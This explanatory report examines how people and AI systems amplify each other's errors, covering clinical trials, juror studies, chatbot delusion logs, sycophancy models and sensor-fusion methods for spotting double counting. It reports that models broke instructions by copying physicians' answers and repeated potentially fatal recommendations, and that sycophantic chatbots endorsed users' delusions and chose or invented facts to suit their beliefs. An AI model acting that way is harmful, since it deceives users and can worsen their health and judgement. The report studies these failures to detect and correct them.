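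Physicians scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they answered before the AI, and 85 per cent when the AI answered first. The last two scores did not differ significantly overall, but on final diagnoses and next steps, physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher when the AI answered first.

In the transcripts, the model appeared not to follow its instructions and to draw on the physicians' answers in its supposedly independent analysis. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this in simulations using cases from the trial. GPT-4o's list of possible diagnoses shared at least three items with the physician's 8.3 per cent of the time when the model worked alone, and 79.4 per cent of the time when it had seen the physician's answers.

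They also tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases. When the physician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly by copying. When the physician's list omitted it, the models included it 5.4 points less often. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro, so the effect depends heavily on the model. All of these models now have successors.

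The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent of the recommended next steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11.1 per cent. When told that the physician was unsure, the three models tested regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and still benefited from good input.

Answering first can therefore backfire if the physician then shows the answer to the AI, because the AI's opinion is meant to be separate but may partly repeat the physician's. On the earlier test for amplification, the AI's output clearly depended on what the physician believed, and the physicians also responded to the output. Their scores on final diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it.

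This is better evidence of two-way influence than any of the military or police cases offer, and the influence was mostly beneficial. To show that a physician and an AI reinforce the same error, researchers would need to find cases where the physician began with a wrong diagnosis, check whether the AI repeated it, and measure whether the physician became more certain. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes such a "reciprocal reinforcement loop" as a possibility but does not test it.

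### How a prediction can create its own evidence

Medical records can create a slower feedback loop. An AI makes a prediction, clinicians act on it, and the results enter the record. If engineers use that record to train or check the next model, the original prediction may seem to have come true.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied the human side of this process in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

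They gave the drug to 89.3 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive but to only 55.7 per cent of the others. Combining these figures with the fixed recovery rates gives the records expected from such a clinic.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 20% |
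| Recovery in the whole group | 65% | 48% |

Anyone who checked the AI by comparing the two groups' recovery would conclude that its labels were correct. A new model trained to predict recovery from the same records would learn that the "highly sensitive" patients do better, and physicians who trusted it would keep treating them more often. But an engineer who compared only treated patients would find that 70 per cent of them recovered in both groups, and would discover the mistake. More such data would not reveal the mistake without that comparison.

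The physicians had the evidence they needed but mostly did not use it. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians gave 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. They had treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and so saw more recoveries after treatment in that group, about 16 per 30 patients compared with eight.

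No one retrained a model in either experiment, so the table illustrates how the loop could continue but does not show that it has in a hospital. The task also gave participants unusually little context. Real physicians would know the patients' histories, and many would expect an AI in clinical use to have passed earlier tests.

Old labels can also distort the tests that decide whether an AI is useful. For *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI trained on labels from a public archive. The AI's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent when their answers were scored against the archive's labels for the 50 images. When the answers were scored against labels from a new panel of three radiologists and trainees, accuracy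 on the 27 clear images rose from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

If an archive misses a disease, a model trained on it will tend to miss the same disease. A student then gains a point for agreeing with the model and loses one for correctly spotting the disease. The panel found disease in five of the 25 knees labeled healthy in the archive, and found no healthy knees among those labeled diseased. But its members often disagreed before they conferred, and with only 27 images a real benefit could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The experiment is better evidence that the choice of labels matters than that the archive was wrong.

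### The legal risk of disagreeing

Physicians may also agree with an AI to protect themselves. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study published in Nature Health in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in the other both before and after.

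*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that jurors sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (74.7 per cent) when the scan was read once, and in 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) when it was read twice. The radiologist disagreed with the AI in both versions, so the comparison measures the effect of a second reading, not the penalty for disagreement. Evidence of that penalty comes from the team's earlier experiment with the same case, in which jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable for a missed bleed if the AI had missed it too.

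Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI because the disagreement "will be used against you" if they turn out to be wrong. The mock trials support this as an account of how jurors think, but they do not show that radiologists change their diagnoses because of it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, may show something similar. Even when the trainees had classified an image correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4 per cent of cases. Either fear of blame or simple deference to the AI could explain this.

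If worry about lawsuits does make radiologists more likely to go along with an AI, their agreement is weaker evidence that the AI is right. Suppose an AI flags a set of scans for bleeds, and a radiologist would report a bleed in 90 per cent of the flagged scans that show one and 10 per cent of those that don't. The radiologist's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of nine. If worry about a lawsuit makes the radiologist go along with the AI in half the cases where they would have disagreed, those figures rise to 95 and 55 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. The report in the patient's file would look the same either way, and a later model might be trained on it.

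The jurors' preference for two readings gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists answer first, though the heart-sound study found no benefit from this. AJMC (2026), a health-care news site, notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

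## Long conversations between people and chatbots

A chat log contains everything the person and the chatbot wrote, in order, so researchers can estimate how much each influenced the other, whereas a patient's file may show only that the physician and the AI agreed. The most detailed study of such logs covers people who used chatbots in their private lives rather than in high-stakes work, but their conversations are among the best places to look for two-way amplification.

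*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. Such cases can't show who influenced whom, because some of these people might have become ill anyway. Experiments can separate the chatbot's influence on the person from the person's influence on the chatbot.

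### How a slight bias grew

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, began with a small human error. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second at a time, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers labelled new groups "more sad" 65.3 per cent of the time.

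The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. In an extreme test, the researchers trained it on random labels, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", and the classifier then gave that answer every time. If the faces don't help to predict the labels, always giving the more common answer is right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random. When the labels were accurate apart from the same small bias towards "more sad", the classifier's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

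Fifty new people then judged groups of faces, saw the classifier's answer after giving their own, and could change their minds. Before they had seen any of the classifier's answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While they worked with it, the average rose to 56.3 per cent, a large effect (0.84 standard deviations), and it reached 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the classifier's answer for that group of faces, so people had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

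Three other groups of 50 saw other people's answers, or received false information about whose answers they were seeing.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer when contradicted | "More sad" answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Classifier | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Classifier | Another person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | Classifier | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
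| People | Another person | 11.3% | No significant rise |

People were two to three times as likely to give way when they thought a machine, rather than a person, had contradicted them. Bias grew more slowly in the all-human version, partly because of how the answers were labelled and partly because of the answers themselves. The people who supplied those answers had first studied the original group's answers, but they had not amplified the bias as the classifier did.

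In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points increased the bias in people's estimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large. A third experiment used pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures. After seeing them, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.4 per cent.

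Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but they did not test a complete one. One group's bias trained the classifier, a different group learned from it, and nobody retrained the classifier on the second group's answers. The experiments establish that a classifier can learn bias from people and pass it on to others, and that an accurate machine can improve people's judgement in the same way that a biased one harms it.

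### A theory of shared delusion

In psychiatry, a folie à deux is a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány and colleagues argue that something similar can happen within a single chat. When a user mentions a suspicion, it becomes part of the chatbot's input, because the chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. Its training has also favoured agreeable replies, because the people who rated its answers tended to prefer them. The user takes the fluent reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and writes the next message with more conviction, and that message becomes input too. If the chatbot stores notes about its users, the belief can carry over into later conversations.

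They expect the risk to be greatest for people who form firm beliefs on little evidence, as people with psychosis often do, and for isolated people, who have fewer chances to check their beliefs with someone else. Two of them have seen similar patterns in patients at British mental health clinics. They acknowledge that much of the theory is speculative and that nobody knows how common the problem is.

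GPT-4o-mini played both sides in their simulations, and every conversation began with a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch. The researchers tried 30 pairings of user and chatbot personalities and had another copy of the model rate the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. After allowing for each side's own earlier paranoia, they estimated coefficients of 0.45 for the user's influence on the chatbot's next message and 0.37 for the chatbot's influence on the user's.

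The second figure is weak evidence about real users. Language models tend to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so the experiment may have measured the same tendency twice. A real worker could also sleep on the problem or ask a colleague about the lunch.

### Four pathways in 390,447 messages

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied chat logs donated by 19 real users. The logs contained 390,447 messages. The users were members of the Human Line Project or people the researchers had found through contacts in the media. At least ten had mainly used GPT-4o.

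A language model flagged messages as endorsing a delusion if the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible. It flagged 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots'. Many of the delusions were that the chatbot was sentient or that the user had discovered a grand scientific theory with mystical overtones.

The researchers then estimated how delusional messages from each side affected later messages from the same side and from the other. This gave them four pathways: chatbot to person, person to chatbot, person to self and chatbot to self. For each one, the model keeps a running total of influence, z:

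z_t = e^(−λ)(z_{t−1} + u_t).

Here t counts the messages of whoever is being influenced, and u_t is the number of delusional messages that the source has sent since the last of these. The total fades by a factor of e^(−λ) each turn, so a larger λ means a shorter memory. The log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a person's next message endorses a delusion are then

α + β_CH z_CH + β_HH z_HH,

where α is the person's baseline, CH stands for chatbot to human, HH for human to human, and each β is the strength of a pathway. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. The researchers looked for the values that made the actual sequence of labels most probable, and allowed baselines and strengths to differ between people.

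The second column of the table uses their average estimates to give the chance that the next message endorses a delusion, in a conversation that has contained no delusional messages until now. The first figure is the chance when the source has not just sent a delusional message, and the second is the chance when it has just sent one.

| Pathway | Chance that the next message is delusional | Half-life of the influence, in turns | Average influence in the logs, in log-odds |
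|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 7% → 21% | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 5% → 8% | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Person to self | 5% → 10% | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 7% → 17% | 2.52 | 1.09 |

People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on people was weaker at first but lasted longer, although more than half of it was also gone after one turn. When the average estimates are added up over all later turns, one delusional message from a person moves the chatbot more than one from the chatbot moves the person (about 1.6 against 0.9 in log-odds). Chatbots had a higher average influence on people than people had on them, mainly because chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often, but the margins of error for the two averages overlap.

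The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the strongest on average. It raised the log-odds of another delusional reply by 1.09, which roughly triples the odds, and in about a quarter of the chatbots' messages it raised the odds more than sevenfold. It also tended to stay high, and the researchers could still detect it 17 chatbot messages later. They could detect the chatbot's influence on people for nine of the person's messages, and people's influence on the chatbot for four chatbot messages.

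This is probably because a chatbot generates each reply from text that includes its earlier replies. In the invented warship case, the officer's log entry raised the classifier's score. A chatbot's own replies can have a similar effect on its later ones, so an error can persist even if the person stops repeating it. Mehta and colleagues note that other researchers are trying to make language models more consistent, which is usually desirable but could make a conversation that has gone wrong harder to correct. They recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether they avoid endorsing one.

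### Did the chatbots cause the delusions to grow?

To test whether influence ran both ways, Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot-to-person pathway and fitted the model again. The fit became significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, p < 0.001), but with 180,921 messages from people, even a weak influence would be statistically significant. With the pathway included, the model's probability for what each person wrote was less than 1 per cent higher on average.

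The test also measures only whether chatbot messages help to predict what people write next, beyond what their own earlier messages predict. Statisticians call this "Granger causality", but it does not establish that the chatbot's messages caused what people wrote. A sleepless night or an evening spent on one theory could produce the same pattern by affecting everything the person wrote. Radio and television have often supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them, and chatbots may sometimes do the same.

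The labels are another weakness. The labelling model read the three previous messages for context, so it may have counted an ambiguous reply as delusional because of what the other side had just written. That would make each side seem to influence the other more than it did. For about a third of the people's messages that the model labelled delusional, most human raters disagreed. The labels also treat hesitant and fervent endorsements the same, so they cannot be used to measure growing conviction.

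The study's model resets all influence to zero when a new conversation begins. That may be reasonable for a chatbot without a memory, but people carry their beliefs from one conversation to the next, so the study probably understates how much people influenced themselves.

These 19 people had experienced severe episodes and chose to give their logs to a study of chatbot harms. People whose chatbots had talked them out of a strange idea would have had little reason to take part, so the study can't show how often conversations lead to such episodes. It also did not model what happened when a chatbot refused to go along with a delusion or corrected it. An experiment to induce long delusional episodes would be unethical, so better causal evidence will be hard to get.

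Despite these problems, the conversations provide more direct evidence of people and AI systems amplifying each other's errors than any case from police work, medicine or the military. The chatbots' replies clearly depended on what people wrote, and people's later messages probably depended on the replies.

### Can a chatbot mislead a perfectly rational user?

To test whether the user's poor reasoning is to blame, Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model of a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Suppose that a vaccine is safe and the user starts out undecided. In each round, the user says that the vaccine is safe or that it is unsafe, choosing according to their current belief. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks, or invents, whatever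 best supports what the user has just said.

Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a user needs 12 more misleading facts than correct ones to become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, this happens to fewer than one user in 100. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic and can invent facts, it happens to half of users, depending on which possibility they name first. A chatbot that invented facts at random misled fewer users than a sycophantic one at every level tested, so the dependence on the user's opinion causes additional harm.

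A sycophantic chatbot can also mislead the user without inventing anything. When the user names the falsehood, at least one of the two true facts seems to support it 64 per cent of the time. When the user names the truth, the chatbot reports a misleading fact only if both facts are misleading, which happens 16 per cent of the time. Combining these figures gives the chance that the next true fact will be misleading.

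| User's belief in the falsehood | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 71% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% |

The sycophantic chatbot helps users who lean towards the truth. But once a user is more than about 71 per cent sure of the falsehood, the true facts it chooses will on average push them further towards it. Three misleading facts in a row at the start are enough to take a user past that point. The lock-in theorem required strong trust in both directions, or a large group, but here one user is enough because the chatbot chooses evidence to suit the user's opinion.

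This user reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot chooses facts at random. Chandra and colleagues also modelled an informed user, who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is during the conversation. The informed user was misled much less often, but when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, they were still misled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent, the user could easily detect the sycophancy. A chatbot that reported only true facts misled informed users more often than one that made facts up, probably because selected facts give users fewer signs of sycophancy.

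The result for informed users is less alarming than the paper's title. By the rules of probability, an undecided user whose assumptions about chatbots are right on average can become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood at most about one time in 99, however the chatbot selects its facts. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase matters when chatbots have a billion users. Real people may also fail to act on what they know. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral.

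The number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths is evidence that the basic mechanism operates in people. Participants who saw only examples that fitted their guess became 9.5 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and those who used the model with its ordinary behaviour became 5.4 points more confident. Participants who saw examples chosen without regard to their guess became 56.8 points less confident. Most of them still failed to find the rule, but they realised that they hadn't found it.

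Later models make the chatbot adapt as well. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes one by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic when the user is satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. However, a chatbot that ignored its users completely would also be a poor adviser. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that a user's statement can be real evidence, and that a chatbot should accept reliable corrections but reject plainly false claims.

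### Most advice may pull people back

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), the largest experiment on sycophancy and choices, found the opposite of a spiral. Each of 1,500 people faced ten decisions from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before everyone made a final choice.

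The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. This effect was significant in ten of the 30 tasks, and the chatbot significantly pushed people apart in only one. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3 per cent expected the chatbot to push people apart in general. A version instructed to be more sycophantic moderated people's choices less, but it did not make them more extreme than the choices of people who had no chat.

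This is probably because the chatbot also told people things they had not considered. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and raised confidence by 0.14, so at least some of the extra confidence was deserved. But in the number game, the examples were the only useful evidence, and choosing them sycophantically removed most of their value.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A single exchange with a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. Conlon and Schwardmann object that this work compared a sycophantic AI with an anti-sycophantic one, so it doesn't show what would have happened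 with no AI.

Both results are plausible, because a chatbot given only one side of a quarrel has few outside facts to offer. Both experiments differ from the donated logs, in which people exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot and often came to see it as conscious. Short conversations may improve the average user's judgement even if very long ones harm a few people.

### Trained operators, procedures and colleagues

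Professional operators have some protection that Torres lacked. They usually work with other people, follow procedures and have a defined task, and many eventually learn whether they were right. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the four studies that found no automation bias all involved experts doing tasks like their real work. Several of the studies that found it used online workers with little reason to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. But expertise doesn't always prevent it, since the physicians who deferred to faulty AI were experts too.

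*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the closest military experiment. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

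The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public. They also considered how well tested the adviser was, switching in 8.5 per cent of cases when told it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The public switched about as often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference.

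However, the cadets were also better at the task, and people who can see the answer for themselves have less need of advice. The cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, nothing a cadet believed could influence it, so the experiment measures deference but cannot test for a loop.

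The literature on intelligence analysts consists mostly of warnings and plans. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay published by the CIA (2026), Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that AI can influence how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. Analysts under time pressure may then accept the AI's text uncritically. Pfaff's recommendations include recording prompts and using several models so that analysts don't all converge on the same answer. The essay reports no experiment.

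IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* describes an American research programme whose aim is nearly the opposite of sycophancy. Its software is meant to point analysts to important evidence they have not considered. The paper cites as a warning the case of "Curveball", a source who fabricated reports of Iraqi mobile biological weapons facilities, while others discounted contrary evidence. No published trial appears to show whether the software changes analysts' conclusions.

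There seems to be no experiment in which trained analysts work with a chatbot for hours while researchers control whether it adapts to their views. Until someone runs one, the finding that applies most readily to their work is that a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones, because this effect depends less on the user's state of mind. An analyst who asks for a first assessment in the morning and a summary in the afternoon, in the same conversation, may get the first assessment back in different words. Even a sceptical colleague who takes over the conversation at the change of shift will inherit that assessment. Starting a new conversation with only the original reports would remove the earlier replies, provided that the chatbot has no memory of them and the colleague does not type the old conclusion back in.

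## How to detect that a joint judgement has stopped testing itself

An analyst will start a fresh conversation with a chatbot only if something suggests that the old one has gone wrong. The analyst's own certainty is no help, because people in a closed loop of belief can feel just as sure as people who are right. But the record of how a belief grew may contain warning signs that anyone can look for without knowing the answer:

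- Confidence rises although no new source has entered. In the invented warship case, the classifier's score went from 55 to 78 because of the officer's own log entry.
- Alternatives vanish from the record before anyone has ruled them out. The KGB's London officers doubted that an attack was coming, but their cables left the doubts out.
- People explain contrary reports away. An FBI examiner put the Spanish laboratory's negative result down to a lack of expertise.
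- Neither the person nor the machine has named anything that would change the conclusion.

These signs mean that nobody is testing the belief, so an error would probably go unnoticed. They don't prove that the belief is false. Someone can justifiably become more certain of what old evidence means by thinking harder about it, and some contrary reports are mistaken.

A missing answer to "what would change your mind?" is the easiest problem to fix. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that software should ask people this question before they approve an important step. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, since those who no longer ask are probably no longer reviewing the judgement. Neither proposal has been tested, and people can always answer the question by naming something that will never happen. A useful answer is an observation that someone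 can make in the time available. For example, the watch officer might say that a radio reply from a fishing crew would count against an attack, and then try to radio the crew.

### A log of the evidence

A written log can show how far confidence exceeds what its sources support. In an invented example, a hospital's security analyst works with an AI assistant that reads computer records. Intruders are using one in 20 of the hospital's accounts after a recent password theft, so the analyst should start from odds of 1:19 that any one account has been broken into. At 02:10, the system reports a login to an employee's account from a foreign country.

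| Time | Entry | Original source | Likelihood ratio | Confidence stated | Confidence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Login from a foreign country | Login record | 8 | 30% | 30% |
| 02:14 | Assistant's summary: "probable intrusion" | Login record | 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 02:21 | Large file transfer | Network record | 3 | 75% | 56% |
| 02:30 | Colleague reads the summary and agrees | Login record | 1 | 85% | 56% |
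| 02:38 | Assistant reassesses: "high confidence" | Login and network records | 1 | 95% | 56% |
| 02:45 | Employee's calendar shows a trip to that country | Calendar | 1/4 | 95% | 24% |

Each likelihood ratio measures what an entry adds to the rows above it, so an entry that only restates an earlier one gets a 1. The three distinct sources multiply the odds by 8 × 3 × ¼ = 6, which raises them from 1:19 to 6:19, or 24 per cent. The analyst, who has decided that the intruder must have altered the calendar, still says 95 per cent, which is 71 percentage points higher. The analyst's confidence rose by 65 points in total, 40 of them in rows with no new source.

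The ratios are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on exact values. If the analyst doubled both ratios that favour a break-in, the sources would still support only 56 per cent.

A log like this cannot reveal a false source or a hidden fault shared by two records. The person filling it in may also choose ratios that suit the belief, so a colleague should preferably choose them. People need to fill in the log as they work, because memory is unreliable about who contributed what. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, and they often blamed the wrong adviser when the results came late.

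### Double counting in sensor networks

Engineers met the same problem when they began to connect sensors. Suppose one radar station sends its estimate of a ship's position to a second station, which merges it with its own estimate and sends the result back. If the first station treats the reply as new evidence, it counts its own measurement twice and underestimates its error. *Sensor Fusion* (2010), a set of lecture notes, calls this an information loop and warns that it can arise wherever observations travel without identifying tags.

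Tagging data with their source lets a station recognise its own data and leave them out. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, stations exchange "innovations" instead of their complete updated estimates. An innovation is the difference between a new measurement and what the station had predicted. People could do something similar by reporting what they have just seen separately from what they conclude.

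Sometimes nobody knows how far two estimates overlap. For these cases Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann devised covariance intersection, a way to combine estimates without claiming more precision than they can guarantee. Let x_A and x_B be two estimates of a position. Each comes with a covariance matrix, P_A or P_B, which states how large its errors tend to be in each direction and how they vary together. The combined estimate x_C and its covariance P_C are

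P_C⁻¹ = ωP_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹,

x_C = P_C[ωP_A⁻¹x_A + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹x_B].

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and engineers usually choose the value that minimizes the combined uncertainty. If the errors were independent, the correct formula would be P_C⁻¹ = P_A⁻¹ + P_B⁻¹, which gives each estimate a weight of 1. Covariance intersection instead gives the two estimates weights that add up to 1.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two estimates of the same number each have a variance of 1. Combining them as if they were independent would cut the variance to 0.5, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1 because the second estimate may only repeat the first.

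The method can still gain something when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one ship's radar measures a boat's east–west position with a variance of 1 and its north–south position with a variance of 9, and another ship's radar does the reverse. With ω at one half, the combined variance in each direction is

1 ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/9) = 1.8.

That is much better than 9, though worse than 1. Anyone who assumed independence would claim 0.9.

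Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the best guaranteed bound for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, the bound may be looser than necessary. The method also assumes that each input's stated error is correct, so if one station is already overconfident, for example because of an earlier loop, the result may be overconfident too.

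Engineers can check for this afterwards by dividing each squared error by the variance the system reported. The results should average about 1. In the earlier example of two estimates whose errors had a correlation of 0.8, someone who assumed independence would get an average of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. An average that stays this high means something is wrong, but *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that a timing error or a poor noise model can have the same effect as double counting.

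### Why text is harder to trace

Unlike a radar track, the assistant's phrase "probable intrusion" has no time, position or stated error. Its wording doesn't match the login record it came from, so a search for duplicates would miss the connection. If the assistant had drawn on both the login and the network records, one sentence would have mixed old evidence with new. A language model's answer may also depend partly on its training data, and nobody can list which of that data influenced a particular sentence.

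Software could require each claim to include the identifiers of the raw records behind it, but someone would still have to check that those records support the claim. After the Minab strike, Palantir reportedly added tools to Maven that do part of this checking by re-examining the intelligence behind a target.

A rough counterpart of covariance intersection would be to count only the stronger of two reports until somebody shows that they have different sources. This prevents double counting but can cause serious errors when the reports are independent. In the earlier example of a rare disease, a hospital that applied the rule strictly would still put the chance of disease at 6.5 per cent after two independent flags, when the true chance was 83.1 per cent, and might send a sick patient home. Checking whether two sources overlap, instead of assuming that they do, is often worth the time.

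### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing

An organisation can easily count how often its staff agree with a machine. But the same rate can come from two accurate judges or from two judges who make the same mistakes. Here are two invented teams, each made up of a person and a machine that answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions:

| | Team with shared errors | Team with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
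| Questions the person got wrong | 100 | 37 |
| Questions the machine got wrong | 100 | 37 |
| Questions both got wrong | 64 | 1 |
| Questions on which they agreed | 928 | 928 |

When their members agree, the first team is wrong about 7 per cent of the time and the second team is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time.

A better measure is the correlation between the errors, φ. If p_H is the share of cases the human gets wrong, p_A the share the AI gets wrong, and p_HA the share both get wrong, then

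φ = (p_HA − p_H p_A) / √[p_H(1 − p_H)p_A(1 − p_A)].

φ is 0 when errors coincide no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always coincide. The first team's φ is 0.6 and the second's is about 0.

A high correlation (φ) between human and AI errors does not by itself show that people and AI are reinforcing each other's mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a φ of 0.41 between the errors of AI models and those of people who had worked without AI. Committees of people and one of the models were both wrong on about 22 per cent of all test items, whereas unrelated errors would have coincided on 13 per cent. These people had not seen the model's answers, so the overlap must have had other causes, such as difficult questions.

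To find out whether working together increases the overlap, an organisation needs to know what its staff would have said alone. It can record their answers before they see the machine's, as in cognitive forcing, or hide the machine's output in a small random sample of cases. It should then look separately at the cases the machine got wrong. Shi and colleagues also tested a system that divided each task into parts and left the uncertain ones to people. With its help, accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points where the model was right and fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent where it was wrong.

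These checks require knowing the correct answers, which may come late or never. When errors are rare, they also require many cases. If a person and a machine are each wrong once in 100 cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only about one case in 10,000. A radiology department might eventually collect enough data, but a warship's crew never will.

### Can a second AI model provide the check?

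A second model is cheap and fast, but it may share the first one's errors. In Shi and colleagues' tests, two models from different companies, Sonnet and Gemini, had a φ of 0.60, higher than the figure for people and models. At that φ, if each model were wrong 10 per cent of the time, the second would also fail on 64 of every 100 questions the first got wrong. A person with the same error rate and a φ of 0.41 would fail on 47.

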